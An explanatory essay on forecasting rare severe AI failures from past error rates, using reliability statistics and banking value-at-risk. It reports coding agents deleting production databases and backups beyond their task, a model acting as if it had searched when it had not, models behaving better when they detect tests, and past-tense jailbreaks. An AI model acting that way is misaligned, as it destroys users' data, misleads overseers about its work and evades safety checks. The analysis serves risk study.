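# Do past error rates of AI systems predict rare severe failures of new models?

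## Error rates, severity and what a forecast would have to do

Before each release, AI developers try to estimate how often and how badly the new model will fail in use. Their evidence is mostly error rates, from earlier models in use and from tests of the new one. Developers and regulators both rely on these rates, often because they have no other numbers. It is much less clear whether error rates for ordinary failures help predict rare, severe ones. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, attributes this difficulty to training. Developers train models to do well on average, and a good average can leave the probability of a very harmful rare event more or less uncontrolled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that over 100 experts helped to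 prepare, describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release often fail to predict what a model does afterwards.

### A wrong date and a deleted database

Bengio and colleagues list outdated information about events among the documented faults of current AI systems. If a chatbot gives a user last year's opening date for a trade fair, the user usually loses a few minutes.

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, was using a coding agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) for a routine job. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports, based on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, that the agent deleted the company's database and all its backups without asking anyone. The resulting outage lasted more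 than 30 hours, and rental businesses lost access to their customer records and bookings.

An *error rate*, or failure rate, is the share of trials in which a defined failure occurs. It depends on what counts as a failure and what counts as a trial, which could be an answer, a conversation, an agent run or, for a self-driving car, a mile. If a model gets one date in 50 wrong, its error rate per answer is 2%. If each conversation contains ten such answers and the errors are independent, about 18% of the same model's conversations contain a wrong date.

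*Severity* is how much harm one failure does. An error rate that counts all failures equally does not measure it. Suppose that over a million tasks, a system gives 20,000 wrong dates and deletes one database. Its error rate is 2.0001%, compared with 2% without the deletion. If each wrong date costs one dollar and the deletion costs a million, the deletion accounts for 98% of the total loss.

Severity is also not always clear at the time. Crane first reported that three months of reservations were gone, then confirmed two days after the incident that he had the data back. A record of losses closed on the Saturday would differ a good deal from one closed on the Monday. Some researchers also treat failures above a certain severity as different in kind. The Alignment Research Center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Its example is the destruction of all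 life on Earth, and a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not qualify. By that standard the PocketOS deletion was nowhere near a catastrophe, though it was far more severe than a wrong date.

The *tail* of a distribution is its rare, extreme end. In a distribution of severities, the deleted database is far out in the tail and the wrong dates are near zero. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are common enough, compared with a bell curve, that a few of them can make up most of the total, as the deletion does in the example above. Risk per input also has a distribution, in which most requests to a model carry almost no chance of a given failure and a few carry a large one.

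A *failure mode* is a distinct way of failing, with its own cause and triggering conditions. The chatbot's wrong date may come from training data that ended too early. The deletion required an agent that met an obstacle in its task and had the power to delete. The two failures could still be causally linked, since both involve acting on a guess without checking it, and the agent's "confession", which Crane published, describes it as guessing instead of verifying. But an agent produces such a text afterwards, when asked, so it is weak evidence of what caused the act.

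A *backward-looking risk measure* estimates future risk from recorded failures or losses. A firm whose agents had completed 50,000 runs without deleting anything would compute a deletion rate of zero. If the next run caused a deletion, the firm would compute a rate of one in 50,001, even though the agent had not become more dangerous.

Such a measure also requires a count of the times nothing went wrong, and for severe AI failures that count is often missing. Fortune (2025) reported in July of that year, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the running system. The agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Readers could learn from the report that this kind of failure happened, but they couldn't calculate its rate,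 because the report didn't include the number of agents that had worked on live databases without incident. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for most risks.

### What can change after the record ends

The model, the inputs and permissions it receives, and the amount of use can all change between the period when past errors were recorded and the period being forecast.

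Permissions are easier to overlook than a change of model, and at PocketOS they allowed an agent's decision to cause an outage. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports Crane's account. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found access to Railway, the company's cloud provider, that was unrelated to its task and included permission to delete. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data. If the agent's access had been limited to the staging copy, the same decision would probably have deleted only a test database. A tester who had watched the agent only under such limits could have recorded the decision and scored it as harmless.

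*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or conditions in the record or test and those in later use. It can happen without anyone intending harm, as when the season changes or a new tool is connected, or because attackers look for inputs that testers did not try. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which simply putting a harmful request into the past tense got around a model's safety training.

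Use can grow by many orders of magnitude between testing and deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed language models that process billions a day.

### Three questions

People who ask whether past error rates predict future failures tend to mix up three questions. The first is about the same model at a larger scale, the second is about the next model in the same use, and the third is about a new model with new abilities or tools. An answer to one does not carry over to the others.

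Jones and colleagues formally state the version of the problem in which the same model is used at larger scale. A tester draws *m* queries, and users later send a far larger number, *n*. They assume that both sets come from the same distribution, which rules out distribution shift and leaves only the difference in scale. Even then, a failure too rare to appear in the tester's *m* queries can appear among the users' *n*.

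In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note that a test of 1 million conversations would be unlikely to catch a catastrophic failure that occurred once in every 10 million. If each conversation has the same independent chance *p* of failure, the chance that *m* conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)^*m*, which is close to e^(−*pm*) for small *p*. In this example *pm* is 0.1, so the chance of seeing no failures is about 90%. In 1 billion conversations, the expected number of failures is 100. A tester would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

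The same formula gives the figures for other rates:

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 trials show no failure | Chance that 1 million trials show no failure | Expected failures in 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | under 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 1 |

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion as too rare to estimate by plain sampling. For a failure with a rate of one in 100,000, that depends on the number of trials. A test of ordinary size will almost certainly miss it, but a million trials will almost certainly produce at least one instance. If the rate is one in a billion, even a million trials will almost certainly produce none.

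A rare failure can be missed in testing and appear in use even if the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work by Jones and colleagues, gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, that fails in thousands of test attempts but succeeds after a million real ones. The Alignment Research Center makes a related point about training. A model could have a small, constant probability of catastrophic behaviour and never show that behaviour in training, yet be likely to show it eventually in use, because it spends more time in use than in training.

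The formula assumes that risk is spread evenly, and it may not be. A rate of one in 10 million could mean that every conversation carries the same chance of failure, or that one conversation in a million contains an input on which the model fails one time in ten and all the others are safe. A test that runs each of a million randomly drawn conversations once has about a 90% chance of missing the failure in either case. But if the risk sits in a few inputs, a tester who finds one and runs it repeatedly will soon see the failure, and so will an attacker. Jones and colleagues find that risk is often concentrated in this way, which gives a forecaster information that the count of failures alone does not.

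The evidence on the scale question is therefore largely statistical. It includes theory on what can be proved from a failure-free record, experience with financial and other losses, where the largest losses may be missing from past records, and experiments that extrapolate from the riskiest test inputs or artificially raise the rate of rare failures.

When a new model replaces an old one in the same use, users keep asking for roughly the same things. The simplest forecast, the *previous-rate baseline*, is that the new model will fail exactly as often as its predecessor did. Williams and colleagues tested this baseline against *deployment simulation*, which replays real past conversations with an unreleased model in place of the old one. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. Such comparisons are the most direct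 evidence on whether past error rates predict rare severe failures in new models. Studies of whether small and severe errors rise and fall together across models are also relevant.

Williams and colleagues, however, counted on detecting uncatalogued kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations, which is 300 times the rate in the 10-million example. Previous rates also exist only for failure modes that someone was already tracking. GPT-5.1 introduced a new one, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

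**A new model with new abilities or tools.** A chatbot that can only write text cannot delete a database, whatever its error rate. If its successor has access to a company's servers, it could delete one, and the chatbot's record contains no trials of that failure. Bengio and colleagues expect the failures of agents to do more harm than those of systems that only produce text, because people have fewer chances to step in, and they doubt that any testing before release can anticipate every failure mode. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method holds up under a step-change in what models can do. They add that old conversations may not elicit the new risks, however many a developer replays. The available evidence is less direct and consists of the severe incidents of 2026 and the test results that came before them, accident records from industries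 that also changed their technology, and the judgement of experts.

Some models recognise when they are being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and this complicates both questions about new models. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will have a lower error rate in the test than in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier.

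### What a forecast would have to deliver

A useful forecast of a rare severe failure would name the failure mode and give its rate per conversation or per run, for stated inputs and permissions. Multiplying that rate by the expected amount of use gives the expected number of failures, and multiplying again by the estimated severity of each failure gives the expected harm. An error in any of these estimates changes the result by the same proportion. If the forecast rate is one in 10 million but the true rate is one in a million, a billion conversations will produce about 1,000 failures when the developer had prepared for 100.

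Someone also has to be able to check whether the forecast was right. After release, Williams and colleagues check whether their list of misbehaviours left out anything important, whether each known misbehaviour became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates came to the real ones. These checks are practical for common faults. But if a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the 1.3 million conversations in their study would contain 0.13 cases on average, and most likely none. A forecast of no failures would then look just as good as a forecast of the correct rate. A forecast of one in a million, ten times too high, would look nearly as good, because even at that rate there is a better than one-in-four chance that 1.3 million conversations contain no failures.

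## What a record with few or no failures can prove

A clean test can miss a rare failure, so a clean record alone gives a developer at most an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were at or above that bound, a clean run of that length would have been surprising.

### The rule of three

The bound comes from the chance that *n* independent conversations are all clean, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if the failure rate is *p*. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean run of 1,000 conversations supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10 million takes 30 million clean conversations. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and the developer needs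 46 million. Similar arithmetic gives the number of miles of driving needed to show that a self-driving car is safe.

One failure in *n* conversations raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two failures raise it to 6.3/*n*. A single failure in 30 million conversations therefore raises the bound only from 1 in 10 million to about 1.6 in 10 million. Fixing the fault weakens the evidence more, because the 30 million conversations tested the system as it was before the fix. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount. They see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

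The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of runs of this length would have no failures. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*n*. Someone deciding whether to release a model probably wants a probability about the model itself, which requires a *prior*, a statement of what they believed before the test.

### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini had in mind requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in civil aircraft. They model failures as random events with a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of running for a time *t* without failure is e^(−λ*t*). They begin with an observer who knows nothing about λ and treats every value as equally likely. After a clean period *t*₀, that observer's beliefs about λ follow the density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging e^(−λ*t*) over this density gives the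 chance of a further clean period *t*:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. An observer with no other evidence therefore has to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds that the next billion will also be failure-free. The odds are worse for software whose use grows quickly. By the same formula, a model with 1 million failure-free test conversations would have about one chance in 1,000 of getting through 1 billion conversations in use without a failure.

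Littlewood and Strigini admit that such total ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how they built a system. So they ask how much prior belief would be enough. Suppose the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has run for a thousand hours without failure in testing. Among the priors they work through that would let an observer accept the system, the least optimistic already gave it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised that observer's confidence only from 46% to 50%.

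Perhaps that confidence could come from the developer's history. If a method has produced *n* products that all met the target, and the observer initially knew nothing about the method's success rate, the probability that the next product will meet the target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successful releases, this probability is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the eleventh will miss. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the products are alike. It also assumes that the earlier releases met the target, and for language models nobody can say that with much confidence if the target is a failure rate below 1 in 10 million.

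### How far more testing goes

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, it would take more than 1.1 million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

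AI developers are in a better position than this because they can run thousands of conversations at once, and they need to count conversations rather than hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if testers can try an input in a tenth of a second. A chatbot is somewhat like that system, although Butler and Finelli note that real-time control systems are nothing like it. Thirty million test conversations would be expensive, but a large developer could run them.

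Testers might need less time if they found faults, fixed them and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 98% to under 0.08% per input over its first six recorded bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the failure probability a flight system would need. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

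In AI systems and other software, common faults cause errors sooner, so testers remove them first and the rare ones remain. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A steep fall in a developer's error rate is therefore mostly evidence that the developer has removed common faults.

Developers can also try to show a low failure rate by multiplying two higher ones, but the product is right only if the failures are independent. For example, if a model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 conversations and a separate monitor misses 1 in 10,000 misbehaviours, the product is 1 in 10 million, and a tester could measure each rate with modest effort. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. Versions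 failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. An unusual request that confuses a model may well confuse its monitor too. To show that the model and monitor rarely fail together, the developer has to test them together, which again takes 30 million conversations.

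### Where language models break the assumptions

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They say other doubts then matter more, such as whether testers can trust the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each result was a failure.

The rule of three assumes that graders catch every failure. If they catch only half, the bound after a clean run rises from 3/*n* to 6/*n*, and if they catch a tenth, to 30/*n*. Grading free text is hard even for known faults, since a false medical answer can look like a good one. For a failure mode that nobody anticipated, the share that graders catch may be close to zero, in which case even a large *n* proves little. Runs that nobody can classify cause a similar problem. *AgentS4D*, a 2026 benchmark of the risks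 of AI agents, computes one of its rates over all scheduled runs and another only over runs with a conclusive outcome. Excluding inconclusive runs may make little difference when failures are common. But if 1% of a million runs are inconclusive, any of those 10,000 could contain a severe failure, so a developer who excludes them can't claim a million runs without a failure.

The assumption that test results are independent is just as doubtful. *AgentS4D* builds its test cases from 76 source tasks, and cases from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. It therefore estimates uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means redrawing whole tasks at random many times and recalculating the failure rate each time. This doesn't work for a clean record, because every redraw also shows zero failures and the resulting interval has no width. A cautious tester with a clean record would count tasks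 instead of cases, and 76 clean tasks give an upper bound of only about 4% on the failure rate. Likewise, a developer who runs 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each has a million trials of the model's randomness but only 1,000 trials of what users might ask. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines whether assuming independence makes reliability claims too optimistic, and derives cautious claims for tests that may be correlated.

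The formula also assumes that test inputs resemble later ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Language models have much more varied users than an operating system at a known site, and some of those users are attackers. Even when testers copy inputs from real use, evaluation awareness can make a model behave differently than it would in deployment. The formula accounts for none of these differences, so a developer can run 30 million conversations without a failure and still be wrong about the rate by a factor of 100 because the conversations came from a month when usage was different.

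### Adding evidence of another kind

If trials alone prove so little, an assessor has to bring in other evidence, such as an analysis of the design, without assuming the conclusion. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced and Strigini, Zhao, Salako and others have extended, tries to do this. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reviews the method. The assessor only has to give a statement they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000", rather than a full prior. The method then finds the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer among all those that fit the statement.

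In this example, the worst prior puts 90% of its weight on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% on whichever higher rate increases the expected failure rate most. Before any tests, that higher rate is 100%, so the expected rate is about 10%. The 10,000 clean tests rule out a system that always fails. The worst higher rate is then about 2 in 10,000, which is high enough to raise the expected rate but low enough that a system could still have passed every test. The expected rate is now 1.04 in 10,000.

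The tests have lowered the estimate a great deal, but no number of clean tests can bring it below 1 in 10,000. The assessor never claimed that the system might be better than that, and a cautious method does not assume it. To go lower, the assessor needs grounds for saying that the system may be entirely free of the fault. That claim is hard to believe about a whole language model but can be reasonable for a single failure mode. For example, an agent without credentials for a live database cannot delete it, so an assessor who has checked the credentials can assign substantial probability to a deletion rate of exactly zero.

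Another approach is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers an aircraft type that may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime but only about 1,000 before certification. Regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of flights by a small fleet. If those flights are safe, they support a claim about the next six months, with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars, in which conservative Bayesian bounds govern each stage of deployment. Such a scheme needs the worst-case probability that software will run without failure for a stated future period, which *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) provides.

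AI developers can stage a release in the same way, and even the ignorant observer's formula gives tolerable odds if the steps are small. A model with no failures so far has a 10-in-11 chance of having none while its total use grows by a tenth. But an aircraft type flies for decades, whereas the four GPT-5 releases that Williams and colleagues studied all came out within eight months. An AI model's record may therefore have to start again just as it becomes long enough to be useful.

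### When a new version replaces the old one

Suppose the old model ran 10 million conversations without a severe failure, and the new one has run 100,000, also without one. One way for the developer to count the old record is to give each old conversation a weight between zero and one, add the weighted total to the number of new conversations, and apply the rule of three to the sum.

| Weight of each old conversation | Effective clean conversations | 95% upper bound on the new model's rate | Failures per billion conversations at that bound |
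|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.1 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 10% | 1.1 million | 2.7 in 1 million | 2,700 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 15,000 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |

Every row uses the same data, but the highest bound is 100 times the lowest because the assumed weights differ. The developer cannot determine the right weight from the two records, because neither contains a failure.

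A weight is also an odd way to describe what might go wrong. It treats the old conversations as diluted evidence about the new model, as if every failure mode had changed a little. The more worrying possibility is that the new model has kept all of the old one's good behaviour and gained one new fault. Say that the developer gives this a 10% chance, and that the new failure mode would occur once in 100,000 conversations. The new model then passes 10,000 clean tests. A model with the fault had a 90% chance of passing them, so the tests are weak evidence against it. By Bayes' rule the probability of the fault is now

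(0.10 × 0.905) / (0.10 × 0.905 + 0.90) ≈ 0.091

or about 9%. Multiplied by the rate of 1 in 100,000, this adds about 9 in 10 million to the failure rate that the developer should expect. The bound from the old record at full weight was 3 in 10 million. One modest doubt about the new model thus contributes three times as much as the upper limit on everything that the old record covers, and the developer would need nearly 130,000 clean tests to bring the two level.

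The numbers in this example are invented. A developer who puts the chance of a new failure mode at 1% instead of 10% will get a smaller contribution, about 0.9 in 10 million. Here too the assumption matters more than the tests, though it is at least about something people can investigate.

### What the old record is worth

Records from earlier versions still carry some evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) objects to the current practice in which assessors either reuse an old record in full or throw it away. Full reuse risks overconfidence, and throwing the record away wastes evidence that was hard to collect.

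Littlewood and colleagues replace the weight with the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, which the assessor has some chance of estimating. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's worst-case expected failure rate is 11%, because these beliefs don't rule out that it fails every time. After ten tests without a failure, the worst-case expected rate falls to 0.5%, and after 1,000 it falls to 0.104%, close to the old system's bound of 0.1%.

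The same formula applies to the two models above. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that the old model's rate was below 3 in 10 million and 90% sure that the new model is no worse. After 100,000 clean conversations, the worst-case expected rate for the new model is about 9 in 10 million. Someone who ignored the old model and had no other beliefs about the rate would expect about 1 in 100,000, so using the old record lowers the estimate by a factor of about ten. If the developer is only 50% sure that the new model is no worse, the worst-case expected rate rises to about 35 in 10 million. This seems to me the strongest argument for using an earlier version's record, but it depends on the developer having good reasons for the 90%.

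Even if a new system is certain to be better than the old one, using the old system's range of plausible failure rates as the prior for the new one gives optimistic answers after clean tests, as Littlewood and colleagues prove. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure rate after 100,000 clean tests is 2.6 in 100,000, while using the old system's range would give about 0.9 in 100,000. This happens because an improvement may turn a gross fault into a subtle one. Clean tests quickly rule out a gross fault but can miss a subtle one, so they can be weaker evidence for a better system than for its predecessor.

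Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate how much evidence an old record provides in a simple case, a self-driving car that has driven through the winter and now faces the summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse, because adverse conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios against 14% of winter ones. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, a weight of 12%. The benefit levels off as the old record grows, because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse, so a developer could not apply the same weight to 10 million conversations. They also keep the car's software the same throughout and leave software updates to future work.

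The confidence itself has to come from somewhere. Littlewood and colleagues suggest several sources:

- For a bug fix, programmers succeed more often than they make things worse, so 50% is a cautious figure.
- If engineers keep the old system and add a safety check or a monitor, confidence can be high, though the addition may bring a design fault of its own.
- Formal analysis of both programs can support a comparison, as far as assessors trust the analysis.

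A release that adds a filter to an unchanged language model resembles the case of the added check. A newly trained model resembles none of the earlier cases very closely, because the change is not confined to one known part and the developer cannot list the differences in behaviour. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, note that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important. Littlewood and Strigini said in 1993 that no convincing measure of similarity between two software products existed, and a developer would need something like one to defend a figure of 90% for a new model.

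Engineers have misjudged whether a good record would carry over to new conditions, even with software far simpler than an AI system. Littlewood and colleagues recall that the Ariane V rocket reused the inertial platform of Ariane IV because engineers believed the new rocket would be no harder on it. That belief was wrong, and the platform's good record on Ariane IV did not protect the new rocket.

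Researchers disagree about how much pessimism this justifies. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Where the evidence is insufficient, they suggest designing the system's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on an extreme claim about its reliability. They reported in 1993 that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its record. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms.

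## Why risk measures built on past losses miss extreme losses

Suppose a developer knows exactly how often its agents do damage, say in 1% of runs. To calculate the expected harm, it also needs the average damage per failure. If damage is heavy-tailed, the average over past failures will probably be too low.

### Half the loss in one event out of 2,000

Statisticians often describe heavy-tailed losses with the Pareto distribution. With losses measured as multiples of the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is *x*^(−α). The exponent α is the *tail index*, and a lower index means a heavier tail. The expected loss is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. When it is finite, the fraction of it that comes from losses above *x* is *x*^(1−α).

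With an index of 1.1, the expected loss is 11, although half of all losses are below 1.9. Losses above 1,000 have a probability of 1,000^(−1.1), or about one in 2,000 events. They contribute about half of the expected loss, because 1,000^(−0.1) is about 0.5. A record of 1,000 events has a 61% chance of containing no loss that large. In records without such a loss, the average loss is about 5.5, or about half the expected loss.

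A longer record helps only slowly. With 6,000 events, the chance of seeing at least one loss above 1,000 rises to 95%. But a quarter of the expected loss comes from losses above 1 million, which occur about once in 4 million events.

| Tail index | Expected loss | How often a loss exceeds 1,000 | Share of expected loss from those events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
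| 2 | 2 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% |

Someone who only counted failures could not tell these four cases apart. The median loss per failure is also similar, at 1.9 in the first row and 1.3 in the last, but the expected loss differs by a factor of seven.

### Value at risk before and during the crisis

Finance offers the best-documented test of such measures because banks record their daily trading results and compare them with a forecast. The forecast is usually *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should have only a stated chance of exceeding over a stated period. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $50 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than that on one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. Banks call such a day an exception.

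Most banks compute value at risk by *historical simulation*. The bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost under the market moves of each of, say, the last 750 trading days. At the 99% level, value at risk is roughly the eighth-worst of those 750 results, so it is the same whether the bank would have lost $60 million or $6 billion on the worst day.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, used confidential daily data from five large US banks, three of which relied on standard historical simulation. They split the data at June 2007, around when the market for mortgage securities first collapsed. Before then, most of the banks had almost no exceptions, which are days when losses exceed value at risk. Their value at risk was about twice as large as it needed to be, partly because their reported profits included fees and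 interest that the measure leaves out.

From June 2007, three of the banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. At the worst bank, exceptions that should have happened two or three times a year happened at a rate of about 25 a year. The exceptions also came in clusters. Over the whole period, from the early 2000s through the crisis, the exception rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from the intended 1%. An auditor who checked only the long-run rate would have passed those four banks, even though almost all the exceptions fell in the crisis.

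The results that banks themselves disclosed for the third quarter of 2007 were just as bad. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, from the trade magazine Risk, reports 16 exceptions at the 99% level at the Swiss bank UBS, its first since 1998. By the rule of three, more than eight years without an exception would have put the daily exception rate below about 0.14%. In that quarter it was about 25%. Credit Suisse had seven exceptions, against two in the first half of the year, and Merrill Lynch admitted that its value at risk had "significantly underestimated actual losses". In 2008 most banks' value at risk rose sharply, but exceptions still "soared", as Campbell reports in *The risk of value-at-risk*.

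Regulators had treated exceptions as an early warning of weak risk models. *Exceptions to the rule*, also from Risk, concludes that the crisis showed exceptions could not predict which banks would fail or get into distress. One likely reason is that an exception counts the same however large the loss. The finance economist Philippe Jorion notes that UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007 alone, and nobody could have inferred such a loss from a count of 16 exceptions.

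### What expected shortfall repairs

In 2012, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international capital rules for banks, proposed replacing value at risk as the basis of its market-risk rules. The new measure would be *expected shortfall*, the average of the losses beyond a given confidence level, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee proposes scrapping VAR*. The old rules had left trading books "materially undercapitalised" before the crisis, according to *Revised market risk framework* (2017), the Bank for International Settlements' summary of the standards the committee adopted in 2016.

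Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond value at risk, so it depends on the size of the worst losses. In the Pareto example, value at risk at the 99% level is 66, while expected shortfall is 724.

Expected shortfall also combines risks more sensibly than value at risk does. Suppose a bank makes two loans of $100 million, each with an independent 0.7% chance of total default. At the 99% level, each loan has a value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one defaults is 1.4%, so together they have a value at risk of $100 million. If the bank checked each loan separately, it would conclude that it had nothing to worry about. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because a portfolio's expected shortfall is never larger than the sum of the expected shortfalls of its parts.

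But a bank has to estimate expected shortfall from losses it has seen or simulated. In a record of 1,000 Pareto losses with index 1.1, the estimate at the 99% level is the average of the ten largest losses. This is typically between 200 and 250, while the true value is 724. O'Brien and Szerszen cite earlier work showing that estimating expected shortfall as accurately as value at risk takes a larger sample. *Goodbye VAR?*, a Risk article from before the proposal, reports that quantitative analysts thought expected shortfall was "not much better".

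The Basel rules partly address this problem by requiring banks to measure expected shortfall under stress. The Basel Committee's aim was a "more prudent capture" of tail risk, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk*. A bank that uses data from a bad period will hold more capital than one that averages over good years. But if the bad period comes from the historical record, the next crisis can still be worse.

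Forecasts of expected shortfall are also harder to check than forecasts of value at risk. A supervisor can test value at risk by counting the days on which losses exceeded it, but testing expected shortfall requires comparing the sizes of a handful of very bad losses with a predicted average. Regulators planned to keep testing banks' models against value at risk even after replacing it for setting capital, which some found odd, according to *In-depth introduction: Expected shortfall*. *FRTB comes too late for Covid crisis* points out that the new rules were not yet in force during the market turmoil of the Covid pandemic, which could have been their first trial.

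### Can anyone model the tail from past data?

Some critics doubt that a better measure would help much. Danielsson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, stresses that data on tail risk are inherently scarce, which gives risk models, including the AI systems that financial firms increasingly use, a blind spot. With Shin and Zigrand, he has studied how risk limits can make a crisis worse. If every bank's value at risk jumps at once, every bank has to sell assets, and the selling causes further losses that no earlier record contains. O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that this effect was strong at the five banks they studied, because value at risk there took months to adjust.

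The statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb applies the argument about averages to wars. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) reject the claim that statistics show the world has become more peaceful. Very large wars are so rare that long quiet periods between them are normal, and Cirillo and Taleb find no visible trend in the number of conflicts over the last 500 years. In a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they argue that the average number of deaths in recorded wars severely underestimates the true average, so they estimate a "shadow mean" from the shape of the tail.

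Their casualty data are poor, so they test how much this matters by redrawing each conflict's figure 100,000 times between its low and high estimates and recalculating the tail index each time. They also warn that a record may change because the people keeping it have changed. Historians long used tax censuses to estimate a fall in China's population after a rebellion, but the censuses may have counted fewer people because the rebellion reduced the number of tax collectors.

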